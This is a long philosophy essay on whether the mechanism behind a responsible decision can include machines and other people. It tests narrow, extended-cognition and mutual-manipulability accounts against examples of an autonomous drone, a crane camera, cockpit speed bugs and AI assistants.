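Fischer and Ravizza's test still yields a result. If the officer had not launched the drone, the bus would have been safe, so the outer path was sensitive to her action. Her reasoning was also responsive to reasons. If she also meets the conditions about knowledge and belief, she is responsible for the destruction of the bus.

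The officer passes the test too easily, because the outer path has to be sensitive only to what she does, and one alternative action is enough. She would pass whether the software selected vehicles at random or almost never mistook a bus for a military truck. Joan could decide where the missile would land but not whether it would hit the city, while the officer could decide whether there would be an attack but not which vehicle it would hit. The test does not distinguish control over whether an attack happens from control over what it hits.

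Whittle's discussion of causation suggests a way to separate them. She describes a patient who needs at least 100 mg of a drug to survive and could receive 0, 100 or 200 mg. He receives 100 mg and lives. The dose made a difference compared with 0 mg, but not compared with 200 mg, so on the view she defends, whether it caused his survival depends on the context, including which alternatives we have in mind. Suppose the officer launched from the north but could have launched from the south, and the software would have selected the bus either way. Launching from the north made a difference to the bus compared with not launching, but not compared with launching from the south. We could then say that she controlled whether there was an attack but not the selection.

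A defender of the narrow view could also strengthen the outer condition by asking how many of the officer's possible orders would have changed the outcome as she intended. For example, would the drone have spared the bus if she had entered "military trucks only"? This keeps the software outside her mechanism but brings the narrow view close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. Her orders express her reasons, so a machine that follows a wide range of orders will indirectly respond to many of those reasons.

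The two-stage account therefore still applies when a machine selects the target, but much then depends on whether the outer path was sensitive enough. The problem of individuation also returns, because we have to keep the outer process the same while we imagine different orders, and it is unclear whether the drone still follows the same process if "military trucks only" activates a different part of its software. Fischer and Ravizza concede that they have no explicit theory of processes either. They reply that if we are unsure about processes in exactly the cases where we are unsure about responsibility, the theory is only as vague as responsibility itself.

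### The operator as supervisor

According to Veluwenkamp (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm has another way to deal with machines that make their own selections. Nyholm thinks we should treat humans as supervisors of autonomous systems and use philosophical work on collaborative agency to understand how the two work together. A commander who sends a badly trained soldier on a patrol does not choose whom he shoots, but she can be responsible for sending him, for giving him vague orders, or for not calling him back. She did or failed to do each of these things through her own reasoning. The officer with the drone could be responsible in the same way, and we would not have to count the drone's software as part of how she decided.

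The comparison between an operator and a commander works only if the operator is in a position to supervise. A commander can question a soldier, watch him train and keep him at the base if he is unreliable. An operator who has ten seconds to approve a target, from a system she did not choose and has never seen tested, can do none of this. The real supervisor may be the person who tested the system and approved it for use, in which case the mechanism to examine is that person's reasoning.

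Unlike a drone, a soldier can also be responsible for what he does. If the supervisor did her job well and the drone still destroys a bus, there may be nobody to blame. And if we take collaboration literally, so that the human and the machine act as one unit, it is natural to ask what mechanism the unit acted from, which would take us beyond the narrow boundary.

### When the machine shapes what the operator sees

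The crane's screen is a harder case for the narrow view than the drone. The screen influenced the operator before she moved, but the outer path begins with her movement, so the sensitivity of that path cannot explain what went wrong. The test is satisfied because the man would have been safe if she had not lowered the load.

On the narrow view, lack of knowledge can still excuse the crane operator. Veluwenkamp makes a similar point about systems that recommend a course of action. If the system gives the operator too little information to assess a recommendation, she may lack the knowledge to judge when to intervene, which she needs to be responsible for her decision. But he uses this to argue that having a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful human control, whereas on the narrow view the crane operator's control is intact.

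The two descriptions may lead to the same verdict about a single accident. But a defender of the narrow view must explain why a distorted input never changes the mechanism, although Fischer and Ravizza think that electronic manipulation of the inputs does change it. They had interference inside a person's head in mind, and the defender could insist that a screen is different because it is outside the person. This reply assumes the mechanism's boundary lies at the edge of the person, which is what the defender was supposed to show.

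## Second view: the mechanism spans people and machines

The narrow view assumes that a decision mechanism lies entirely within a person. According to two theories in cognitive science, thinking can extend beyond the person, and either theory could justify including software in the mechanism. Extended cognition is the theory that one person's thinking can include things outside her body. Distributed cognition is the theory that people and their instruments can jointly do what we usually expect of a single mind. Writers on responsibility sometimes cite both, but the theories imply different answers about who decided.

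### Otto and his notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into slots. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, compared with about 1,000 milliseconds to turn it in one's head. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who measured this, found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to put it in place.

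Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player whose brain implant turns shapes as fast as the computer does. We would presumably count the implant's work as part of her thinking. The button does the same work, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside her skull. We can't exclude the button for that reason, because whether being outside the skull matters is the point in dispute. They conclude that if we would count a process as part of someone's thinking when it happened in her head, we should also count it when it happens elsewhere.

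This is the best argument for a wide boundary. If location makes no difference, Fischer and Ravizza's view of electronic interference inside the head also applies outside it, so the crane operator's faulty screen changes her mechanism.

Clark and Chalmers make a similar argument about beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto believed it even before he opened the notebook. Saying instead that he believed only that the notebook contained the address would add a step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, and nobody adds a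 step about Inga's memory to explain what she does.

They list four features that make Otto's case clear:

- he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant;
- he can get the information without difficulty;
- he automatically endorses what he finds; and
- he consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They are less sure that the fourth is necessary, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. The first three exclude many tools. If Otto looked something up once in a guidebook, we would be much less likely to say he had believed it all along.

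If a crane operator has relied on the same screen for years, finds it easy to read and never doubts it, the screen meets the first three conditions. The engineers who wrote its software don't, because she cannot consult them during a lift. "The Extended Mind" therefore supports a boundary that includes the screen but leaves out the company that made it.

### A cockpit that remembers

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins studies a larger unit. He is a cognitive scientist and pilot who has observed crews on more than 100 airline flights. His example is the landing approach in the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized passenger jet.

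An airliner's wings are shaped for high speeds and can't hold the plane up at low ones, so the crew extend panels called flaps and slats as they slow down. The plane may stall if they do this too late, and the air puts too much load on the panels if they do it too early. The right speeds depend on the plane's weight.

About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the crew still have time, the pilot who isn't flying reads the weight from a gauge and finds the card for that weight in a booklet. The card for 122,000 pounds gives 227 knots as the minimum speed with everything retracted, and 128 knots as the landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees. He posts the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then marks the speeds by sliding small pointers, called speed bugs, around the edge of his own airspeed indicator. During the approach, the flying pilot watches the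 needle move towards a bug and calls for the next flap setting, so he only needs to remember what the bug stands for, not the number.

Hutchins writes that speed bugs "are part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds." He thinks it is a mistake to call them a memory aid, as people often do, because they don't improve either pilot's memory. He concludes that systems larger than an individual can have cognitive properties that don't reduce to those of their members.

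His account describes a standard procedure, and he calls it somewhat stylised. According to a later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, his account improves on studies of individual pilots but still falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint system.

Otto's notebook changes what Otto believes, whereas the speed bugs let the crew land safely even if neither pilot can state the speeds. Hutchins also doesn't require trust. A pilot who doubted the booklet and checked every card against the gauge would still be part of the system, and would make it work better. Clark and Chalmers would be less inclined to count the booklet as part of that pilot's mind.

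In Clark and Chalmers's theory, a mechanism has one person at its centre and includes only what that person relies on. In Hutchins's theory, it can include two pilots, a booklet and perhaps the airline that wrote the procedure, and it need not have anyone at its centre. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Clark and Chalmers, but they also want to include the reasons of designers and legislators, whom a soldier can't consult in the way Otto consults his notebook. They therefore need a theory more like Hutchins's.

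### From cognition to responsibility

Neither theory was originally about blame, but Hanson (2008) addresses moral responsibility directly in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*. He observes that social theorists increasingly explain actions by combinations of people and things, and he proposes that these "extended agencies" should also bear moral responsibility. He defends this with a consequentialist view on which moral responsibility is a kind of causal responsibility. In the case of the drone that destroyed a school bus, his proposal would make the officer, the drone and its software responsible together, because together they caused the destruction.

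This is hard to combine with guidance control. A person under hypnosis can cause a death just as a murderer can, and Fischer and Ravizza's theory is meant to distinguish the two. If causing an outcome as part of a larger whole were enough for responsibility, we would not need to ask whether the mechanism responded to reasons or whose it was.

Heersmink (2017) compares distributed cognition with theories of distributed morality. Luciano Floridi's theory concerns large systems of many agents, while Peter-Paul Verbeek's concerns small associations of a person and a technology. Both treat moral agency as a property of the whole system. The comparison is useful because it separates the claim that a system can store and use information from the claim that it can deserve blame. Hutchins has good evidence that the first is true of a cockpit but offers none for the second.

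In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) distinguish control, which is a capacity, from the activity of controlling, without relying on any theory of the mind. A guard who watches a bank's entrance all night while robbers tunnel in from below is controlling but has no control. Members of a university department who install automatic lights no longer flip a switch, but they keep control of the lighting if they can reverse the decision at a meeting. If administrators imposed the lights and the department had no say, its members would not have control, even if they liked the result.

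They also argue that control over external systems is the same in kind as control over our own bodies and minds. We delegate walking and typing to processes we don't attend to, and we can be as ignorant of our own psychology as of a machine. They cite research in which words associated with old age made people walk more slowly without realising why. They acknowledge the controversy over whether such results replicate, but say that little in their argument depends on them.

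This shows that people can delegate a task without losing control of it, but not that the thing they delegate to is part of how they decide. A defender of the narrow view can accept everything about the lights and say that the members decided by reasoning, and that the lights are on the outer path from their decision to its effects. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio also separate control from responsibility. They think a political leader who approved the use of autonomous drones may be responsible for what the drones do even if she can't shut them down and so no longer controls them.

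### Coupled to a process, or part of it

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, the best-known critics of extended cognition, contributed a chapter to Menary's *The Extended Mind* (2010). They object that the view confuses being coupled to a process with being part of it. A crane's winch, for example, depends on a power station from moment to moment, and the station adjusts its output to the load, but we wouldn't normally conclude that the station is part of the crane.

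The objection defeats one argument for the wide boundary. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the external component makes a coupled system less competent, just as removing part of the brain would. Removing the power station would also make the system less competent, so a loss of competence can't be enough to show that something is part of a mind. But they also argue that the notebook does the job of a memory. The power station does nothing that we would call thinking if it happened in someone's head, so this second argument doesn't imply that it is part of anybody's mind.

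Adams and Aizawa also deny that the notebook does the same job as a memory. They argue that ink marks have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas brain states have meaning of their own. This matters less for guidance control than for the theory of mind. Because Fischer uses "mechanism" loosely, defenders of the wide view need to show only that reading the screen was part of how the operator decided, not that the screen thinks or understands.

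This view still needs a rule that separates parts of the mechanism from mere causes. The power supply to the crane's screen and the daylight in the yard are both causes of what the operator sees. Clark and Chalmers's conditions don't clearly exclude the daylight, since it is usually there when she needs it. A wide theorist might adopt the philosopher Carl Craver's experimental test for telling parts from background conditions.

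### Part of the thinking, but not of the responsibility

Even if the notebook is part of Otto's mind and the bugs are part of the cockpit's memory, it may not follow that they matter to anyone's responsibility. Giere (2008) argues in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, a reply to Hanson, that an object can be causally necessary to what a complex whole does without bearing any moral responsibility for it. He thinks this is true even if we accept a consequentialist view of morality.

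An example from Hutchins illustrates the gap. An orange bug marks the target speed for landing, and its base is about ten knots wide. The pilot who isn't flying can therefore tell whether the plane is within five knots of the target by checking whether the needle points at any part of the bug. An engineer who wrote the specifications for a similar instrument told Hutchins that they don't give a width for the base. The engineers made it wide enough to find easily but narrow enough not to hide more than one large mark on the scale. Pilots discovered the other use, and the bug's width now saves them some arithmetic. If a later model had a wider bug and a crew misjudged their speed as a result, we could hardly blame the engineers, who didn't know that pilots were using the width to measure speed.

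Giere's objection is decisive against anyone who wants to blame the bug, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't want to hold machines responsible. They include machines in the mechanism because they want to know whether the whole arrangement responds to human reasons, and the answer can differ from that for any one person. Suppose a printer's error puts 108 knots on the card instead of 128. Both pilots set their bugs to 108, and the bugs match each other and the card when they check. Each pilot reasons well, but the cockpit as a whole can't detect that the plane is flying too slowly to land safely.

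On the narrow view, the pilots' ignorance of the misprint would excuse them, provided they had no reason to doubt the card. On the wide view, they lacked control. An advantage of the wide view is that it explains why so many checks achieved nothing, since they all depended on the same card. But an ordinary accident investigation could show this too, and knowing it wouldn't tell us who is responsible for the misprint.

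### Whose mechanism is it?

The ownership condition need not be a serious problem for a single person with a tool. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018), which concerns an implant and weakness of will, describes ownership as an attitude that people take towards a kind of process, and nothing in that description requires the process to be biological. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter. She knows that the coin is random and chose to rely on it, so she can't blame it for the result. Clark and Chalmers suggest that Otto himself is an extended system that includes his notebook. If so, ownership does not have to connect Otto to a mechanism outside him.

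A mechanism that spans many people is harder to assign. One could say they own it jointly, because each regards it as "ours" and accepts that they can fairly be held responsible for what it does. Two pilots come fairly close to this when they announce in turn that their bugs are "set" and "cross-checked". Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's beliefs can partly consist of another's states of mind, but they require high trust, reliance and accessibility, and their main example is an unusually interdependent couple. An engineer and a soldier who have never met don't have that relationship. If the soldier accepted blame for the whole mechanism anyway, she would be answering for decisions she knew nothing about and couldn't have changed.

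Another answer is that the group itself is the owner. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that such group agents are possible, partly by showing that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose three managers must decide whether to release the crane's camera system, and all agree that they should release it only if the camera is reliable and the operators understand its limits.

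| | Is the camera reliable? | Do operators understand its limits? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition for release, but a majority also rejects the release. To be consistent, the company could vote only on the two conditions and let the decision follow from the results. It would then release the system although two of the three managers think it shouldn't. List and Pettit infer that a group with such procedures can have views of its own. They consider such a group fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the relevant reasons and controls what it does.

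This is the most promising answer for a company or an army. Such an organisation can recognise reasons, act on them and change its procedures after a mistake. It is less clear that it can see itself as a fair target of resentment, but it wouldn't need to if Fischer dropped that requirement. However, the people and machines behind an accident often don't form one organisation. The crane operator works for a builder, the software comes from another company, and they share no procedure for making decisions. They may be a system in Hutchins's sense without being a group agent in List and Pettit's.

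We would also need to know whether the individuals remain responsible. *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy* (2010) raises the question of whether extended entities could be responsible in addition to the individuals we usually blame, or in place of them. If extended entities took their place, a manager could escape blame by working through a large enough system. *Socializing Responsibility* defends the idea that institutions and groups can be responsible agents, but also includes the more modest proposal that an institution may be responsible when individuals lack the knowledge they need. People can form beliefs virtuously and still be wrong, because they depend on others to show them which sources are reliable. If the builder had certified the crane's screen as safe, the builder might be responsible for the operator's false belief that the yard was clear.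 That would be a good reason to blame the builder, but it doesn't require a single mechanism that includes both the builder and the operator.

A third possibility is for each person to own a part of the mechanism and answer for a definite job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on van den Hoven's earlier idea of a "meta-task" responsibility. Before starting work, a pilot should check whether the systems around him will let him do what he ought to do, or have somebody check for him. He can't check everything himself, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and the designers are obliged not to make these checks unduly difficult.

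This is an attractive way to run an airline, but it separates two requirements that belong together in Fischer and Ravizza's theory. They require the same mechanism to be both responsive to reasons and the agent's own. If we test the whole system for responsiveness but people own only its parts, nobody owns the mechanism we tested. If we test each person's part separately, we are back to several narrow mechanisms. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this problem by replacing ownership with tracing, but then nobody has to own the whole mechanism.

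### Generative AI as part of a person's mind

The wide view is strongest when one person relies on one tool, so it might seem to suit generative AI systems, which produce text and other content on request. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail their conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Someone who consults an AI assistant about most decisions may be all three. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues treat a person using such an "AI-extender" as a hybrid system. They think the technology can expand what she can do as a moral agent, but can also undermine her autonomy and reduce her responsibility.

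An assistant on a phone easily meets the conditions of availability and access. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, describe one that reads its user's emails, calendar and location, and can tell her when to leave for a meeting without her checking any of them. They argue that an AI assistant, unlike a human one with her own point of view, exists only in relation to the user's context. This makes it sound rather like Otto's notebook. However, the company that trains the assistant can change it overnight and may have aims that the user doesn't share.

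Earlier endorsement is a harder condition to meet. Otto wrote the address in his notebook himself, but an AI system composes an answer the user has never seen. Schiller and colleagues point out that writing something coherent used to require at least a little know-how, whereas people can now produce fluent text about subjects they don't understand. They ask whether we can take responsibility for such work and feel that it is ours.

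Clark and Chalmers can treat earlier endorsement as optional because they offer a theory of belief, and a person may still believe something that someone else planted in her. Fischer and Ravizza can't treat it as optional, because they introduced ownership to handle cases where hypnotists or brain surgeons plant things in people. An AI system could therefore become part of what a person believes without becoming part of a mechanism that is her own.

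Persuasion also creates a problem for automatic endorsement. Unlike Otto's notebook, an AI system can offer the user reasons, adapt them to her objections and so produce the trust that would qualify it as part of her mind. If such trust were enough, a sufficiently persuasive sales program would qualify. It seems better to require trust based on something other than the system's own persuasion, such as a record of correct answers that the user can check. This would also fit Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that people take responsibility on the basis of appropriate evidence.

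But requiring trust to be automatic leads to an odd result, even when the trust is well-founded. Suppose two officers use the same targeting program, which worked well in training but often mistakes buses for military trucks on real roads. One officer checks each recommendation against other sources and rejects several. The other approves them all, as people who rely on AI advice sometimes do. On Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the program is more clearly part of the second officer's mind than of the first's. If it is also part of his decision mechanism, that mechanism is bad at recognising buses, and he may lack guidance control over the strikes he approves. His carelessness would then give him an excuse that the careful officer doesn't have.

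One reply is that he is responsible for having come to rely on the program without checking it. This seems right, but he made that choice before the program was part of how he decided. To explain why he is to blame, a defender of the wide view therefore has to appeal to a time when the mechanism was only his own reasoning.

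## Third view: experiments on the parts can fix the boundary

Biologists also have to tell the parts of a mechanism from the things around it. If you tap the roundworm *C. elegans* on the head, it backs away, and biologists find out by experiment which of its parts produce this movement. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, describe three kinds of experiment on a neuron called ALML, which senses touch. A biologist can disable the neuron, tap the worm and see whether it still backs away. She can stimulate the neuron without tapping the worm and see whether it backs away. Or she can tap the worm and record whether the neuron fires.

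The third view is that similar experiments could show whether a screen or an engineer belongs to the mechanism behind a decision. If so, nobody would have to rely on intuition about where a person ends.

In the philosophy of science, an explanatory mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities produce some phenomenon, such as the worm's reversal. A part is constitutively relevant to the mechanism when its activity is one of those that produce the phenomenon. The tap is not constitutively relevant because it only triggers the mechanism, and neither is the oxygen around the worm, because it only allows the mechanism to run.

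### Mutual manipulability

Carl Craver proposed a test of constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. Let S be a system that does ψ, and let X be something that does φ. For example, S could be the worm, ψ reversing, X the neuron and φ firing. X's φ-ing is part of S's ψ-ing if:

- X is part of S;
- some ideal intervention on X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing; and
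- some ideal intervention on S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

The term "ideal intervention" comes from James Woodward's theory of causation. An ideal intervention on the neuron can affect the worm's movement only through the neuron. If the electrode also made the muscles twitch directly, the experiment wouldn't show what the neuron does.

Craver adds that X's φ-ing is irrelevant if neither intervention works. If only one works, Craver and colleagues leave open whether X's φ-ing is relevant.

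Craver and his critics discuss brains and cognition, not blame, so applying the test to the crane goes beyond what they claim. Let S be everything on the building site that bears on the lift, and let ψ be lowering or holding the load depending on whether somebody is in the drop zone. An experimenter intervenes on ψ by putting a person in the zone or taking one out.

The camera's classifier is the program that sorts images by whether they show a person. If the experimenter switches its output from "clear" to "person present" while the yard is empty, the operator waits. If the experimenter sends people into the zone one after another, the output changes about three times in ten. Both interventions work, so the classifier is part of the mechanism. It passes even though it misses about seven people in ten, because the test requires only that some intervention works.

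The operator's attention also passes the test. If an experimenter distracts her just as a warning appears, she lowers the load when she would otherwise have waited. If the experimenter places someone where the camera can detect him, the warning draws her eyes to the screen.

Cutting the screen's power supply stops the warnings, which changes what happens in the yard. But a person in the drop zone has no effect on the supply. Because only one of the two interventions has an effect, the test doesn't settle whether the supply is part of the deciding mechanism.

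It is easier to show that the maker's engineer is not part of the mechanism behind a particular lift. The lift goes the same way whether she is working on the camera software at the time, working on something else or asleep, and putting a person in the drop zone does not change what she is doing.

A different ψ is the system's improvement, over a year of updates, at noticing people after near misses. The system improves if the programmer corrects the software, but not if the maker takes her off the project. A year with many near misses also brings her many reports and changes what she works on, so she now passes both tests. The operator's attention passes too, since the operator has to notice near misses to report them, and so does the classifier, since the improvement is largely a matter of changes to it. The power supply is still only something the other parts need.

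But the engineer must also be part of S, and she works in another city. She is part of S if it includes the company, but not if it is only the building site. We have to choose S before we start, and we can't use an experiment to make that choice.

Michael Baumgartner and Wendy Wilutzky raised the same difficulty about minds, that we must already know what is part of what before we can apply the test. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, replies that the first condition is very weak, because it requires only that X's activity take place within the region of space and time that S's activity occupies. In this sense, a mouse's digestion is part of its finding its way through a maze, so admitting that something is a part concedes little. This is a good reply for a person's moving eyes, but it doesn't help with the engineer, because it isn't clear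 what region a crane and its maker jointly occupy.

We can't simply drop the condition from the original test either. Tiredness makes people sleep, and sleep makes them less tired, so each can change the other, but as Krickel points out, neither is part of the other.

### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016, and Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini in 2017, that nobody can carry out the intervention in Craver's third condition. Baumgartner and Casini restate the argument in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025). An ideal intervention on the worm's reversing would have to affect the neuron only by way of the reversing. But the reversing consists of what the worm's parts do, so anything that changes it also changes some of those parts directly. The reversing also can't cause the neuron to fire, because a cause must be distinct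 from its effect, and the firing is part of the reversing.

The crane experiments avoided this problem because they changed what sets the system off, the presence of a person, and not the system's response as a whole. Craver and colleagues revise the test in the same way. They treat a phenomenon as a process with a start and an end, such as the tap and the backward movement. On the revised test, four conditions are together enough to show that X's φ-ing is a part:

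- if an experimenter starts the process but blocks X's φ-ing, the end changes or does not occur;
- if she stimulates X's φ-ing, the end occurs;
- if she starts the process and the end occurs, she also detects X's φ-ing; and
- the φ-ing is of the same kind, and within overlapping ranges, in all these experiments.

They explain that these experiments work because a part lies causally between the start and the end.

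The condition about matching ranges matters for the crane. Suppose the classifier gives each image a score from 0 to 1, and the screen shows "person present" at 0.5 or above. A man at the edge of the zone raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4. If an experimenter sets the score to 0.9, the warning appears and the operator waits. So the man can change the score, and the score can change what the operator does, but he never raises the score enough to affect her.

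Baumgartner and Casini reply that the revised test can give the wrong answer even with this condition. They prove this with a set of equations, but a second crane illustrates the problem. By day, its operator can see the yard and ignores the screen, although the camera detects people well. At night, she relies on the screen, but the camera detects shadows as people, so the screen always shows "person present". An experimenter working at night can make her lower or hold the load by changing what the screen shows. By day, he can put somebody in the yard and find that the screen shows "person present" and the operator waits. All four conditions hold, but a person's presence never affects the lift through the camera. To avoid the mistake, he would have to keep the circumstances the same throughout and block the other route, her direct view of the yard.

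They also object that the revision gives up what made the original test interesting. Finding the parts of a mechanism becomes a matter of finding the causes between two events, which scientists already have methods for. Passing the revised test is also sufficient but not necessary for being a part, so failing it never shows that something isn't one.

Craver and colleagues accept that the revised test misses some parts. Blocking one kidney may change nothing because the other takes over, although both normally do the work. They also think the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals, is part of how the bicycle works, even though pedalling doesn't change it and nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it. If they are right about the bracket, the crane screen's power supply could be a part too. Baumgartner and Casini answer that there would then be as much reason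 to count gravity and the friction of the road as parts. It seems better to exclude both the power supply and the daylight in the yard from the mechanism.

Couch and Harbecke's account starts from sets of conditions that are jointly sufficient for a phenomenon. As Craver and colleagues summarise it, a component is a necessary part of such a set but is not sufficient by itself. This could deal with the kidneys, because each is necessary to a set that doesn't contain the other. It seems less helpful with the power supply. The camera, the classifier, the screen and an attentive operator are sufficient for a warning to stop the lift only if the screen has power, so the supply is as necessary to the set as the classifier is.

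In Baumgartner and Casini's own theory, a phenomenon's constituents are a minimal set of its parts. Any cause that changes the phenomenon must also change at least one part in the set, however many further causes investigators try. This excludes the bicycle's bracket and would presumably exclude the power supply. The result is always provisional, because someone may later find a cause that changes the phenomenon without changing any part in the set. The theory still requires constituents to be parts of the phenomenon in space and time, so it is no easier to decide whether the engineer is one.

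### Eyes and arms

In 2012, David Kaplan used Craver's original test to look for the boundaries of cognition. He thought the debate about extended cognition had stalled because each side relied on an account of cognition that the other rejected, whereas the test doesn't need one.

Kaplan's example, as Krickel describes it, is an experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks. They kept looking back at the pattern instead of memorising all of it. Giving them the task changed their eye movements, and when the experimenters made them keep their gaze fixed, they took much longer to finish. Kaplan concludes that the eye movements are part of the mechanism behind the memory task. Gravity isn't, because changing it could affect the copying but the copying can't change gravity. This is the same mixed result as for the crane's power supply. Krickel can use it to exclude gravity because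 she reads Craver's conditions as both necessary and sufficient, whereas Craver and colleagues say they are only sufficient.

Krickel worries that the test still admits too much. Subjects can't copy the blocks if someone holds their arms, and their arms move differently if someone changes the pattern. The arms therefore pass the test as easily as the eyes do. By the same reasoning, Otto's legs would be part of the mechanism by which he finds his way to the museum. Nobody in the debate regards this as evidence that thinking extends beyond the brain, since we obviously need our bodies to move around.

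She therefore adds the condition that a part of the mechanism is cognitive only if it is present in every version of the task that uses the same mental capacity. The arms fail this condition, because subjects could say where each block should go while a computer moved it. The eyes might also fail it if blindfolded people could copy a pattern by touch, but she knows of no study that has tried this. Her most promising candidate for a cognitive part is gesture, which researchers have observed in several kinds of spatial problem, although nobody has shown that it occurs in all of them.

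Krickel's condition would favour the narrow boundary in the crane case. An operator can decide whether it is safe to lower a load by looking at the yard or listening to a colleague on the radio instead of using the camera, but she uses her judgement each time. This seems a poor reason to exclude the camera from an account of responsibility, because Krickel asks what belongs to a general capacity, whereas Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns the actual sequence. The fact that the operator could have used a radio doesn't establish which mechanism she acted from when she used the camera.

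Gillett and colleagues (2022) defend mutual manipulability against Baumgartner and Wilutzky. They want to prevent "cognitive bloat", in which a cognitive system expands to include everything that causally affects it. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the revised test can't prevent this, because it can show that an outside object belongs to a mind but can never show that one doesn't. The test would bias a dispute about responsibility in the same way, since experiments whose only possible results are "part" and "not yet known" can widen the boundary but never narrow it.

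### Explaining an action and being responsible for it

Even a perfect test of constitutive relevance might not determine what to hold fixed when we ask about guidance control. Fischer uses "mechanism" loosely, whereas an explanatory mechanism can be very detailed. The explanation of the worm's reversal runs from muscles and neurons down to receptors and ions, and a full explanation of the crane operator's decision would include the neurons that fired when she read "clear". If we held all of that firing fixed, she could never notice a new reason, as McKenna said about neurological descriptions in general. We would have to choose a coarser description, and the test doesn't determine which one.

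Fischer and Ravizza also need to know when two cases involve the same *kind* of mechanism. Craver and colleagues say their account covers particular mechanisms and that they haven't yet extended it to types. An experiment might show that a burst of energy is part of the process when Brown resists Plezu. It wouldn't show whether Brown acts from the same kind of mechanism with the extra energy as without it, which is what Fischer, Ravizza and McKenna disagree about.

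Ownership is another difference. The violent desire that scientists implanted in Judith would probably pass the test, because strengthening it would make her more likely to hit her friend, and provoking her would arouse it. The desire is part of what produced the blow, whoever put it there, but for Fischer and Ravizza its origin is why she isn't responsible.

Still, both kinds of inquiry involve reasons not to lower the load. We imagine such reasons when we test the operator's mechanism for responsiveness, while an experimenter who puts a person in the drop zone supplies a real one and can then record what changes before the operator waits. Experiments can therefore show the route by which reasons affect an action. This helps a defender of the wide boundary, who claims that the screen is part of how the operator responds to people in the yard.

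This view helps less with the accident. The camera did not register the man, so the screen would have shown "clear" with or without him, and no process led from his presence through the classifier to her decision. Craver and colleagues say that we identify the parts of a stopped clock by first thinking of it running. Similarly, we could identify the parts of the crane system from the 30 cases in which it works, and say that this mechanism failed when the man was in the yard. But that assumes the same mechanism operates when the system fails as when it works, which the experiments don't establish.

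### A different boundary for each phenomenon

Craver and colleagues insist that there is no mechanism of the worm as such, only mechanisms for the things it does. *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* gives the example of a car. The engine, the accelerator and the petrol tank are components of the mechanism that makes it accelerate, but the windscreen wipers are not. If we asked instead how the car gets safely through a rainstorm, the wipers would presumably count as components.

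The crane has at least three mechanisms in this sense, depending on what we want to explain.

| Phenomenon | Start | End | What lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classification | Light reaches the camera | A message appears on the screen | Camera and classifier |
| The decision to lower | A message appears on the screen | The operator moves the lever | Her attention and judgement |
| The accident | The maker receives its first near-miss report | The load hits the man | The engineer's handling of the report, the classifier, the operator and the winch |

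The correct boundary is narrow when explaining the decision to lower and wide when explaining the accident. Two people could agree on the result of every possible experiment and still disagree about the boundary, because they want to explain different things.

We might be able to use the theory of guidance control to choose the phenomenon. In that theory the mechanism leads to an action, so the process should end when the operator moves the lever. Its starting point is less clear. The reason to wait was the man in the yard, and if the process starts with him, the camera and the screen lie between the reason and the action. But Fischer treats knowledge as a requirement separate from control, which suggests starting with what the operator was aware of. In that case, only her own thinking lies between the start of the process and the action.

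An experiment can't settle this, but the choice is now between the operator with her screen and the operator without it. The engineer isn't part of either mechanism, because nothing she does during the lift comes between the man and the lever. A near-miss report is also a reason, as a defender of a wider boundary could say, but it is a reason for the engineer to act on, by correcting the software.

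### Showing that someone had no control

The test may be most useful for checking claims that a human was in control. Suppose the builder's rules require a supervisor to oversee every lift. His tablet shows the same warnings as the operator's screen, and he is supposed to press "approve" before the load comes down, but the crane moves whether or not he presses it. A person in the drop zone can change what the supervisor sees and does, but nothing the supervisor does changes the lift.

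Craver's book has a similar case. Blood flow in the brain increases while someone performs a mental task, but preventing the increase would not stop her from performing it, so he excludes the blood flow from the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini point out that he is treating one failed intervention as enough for exclusion, although he says elsewhere that his test is only a sufficient condition.

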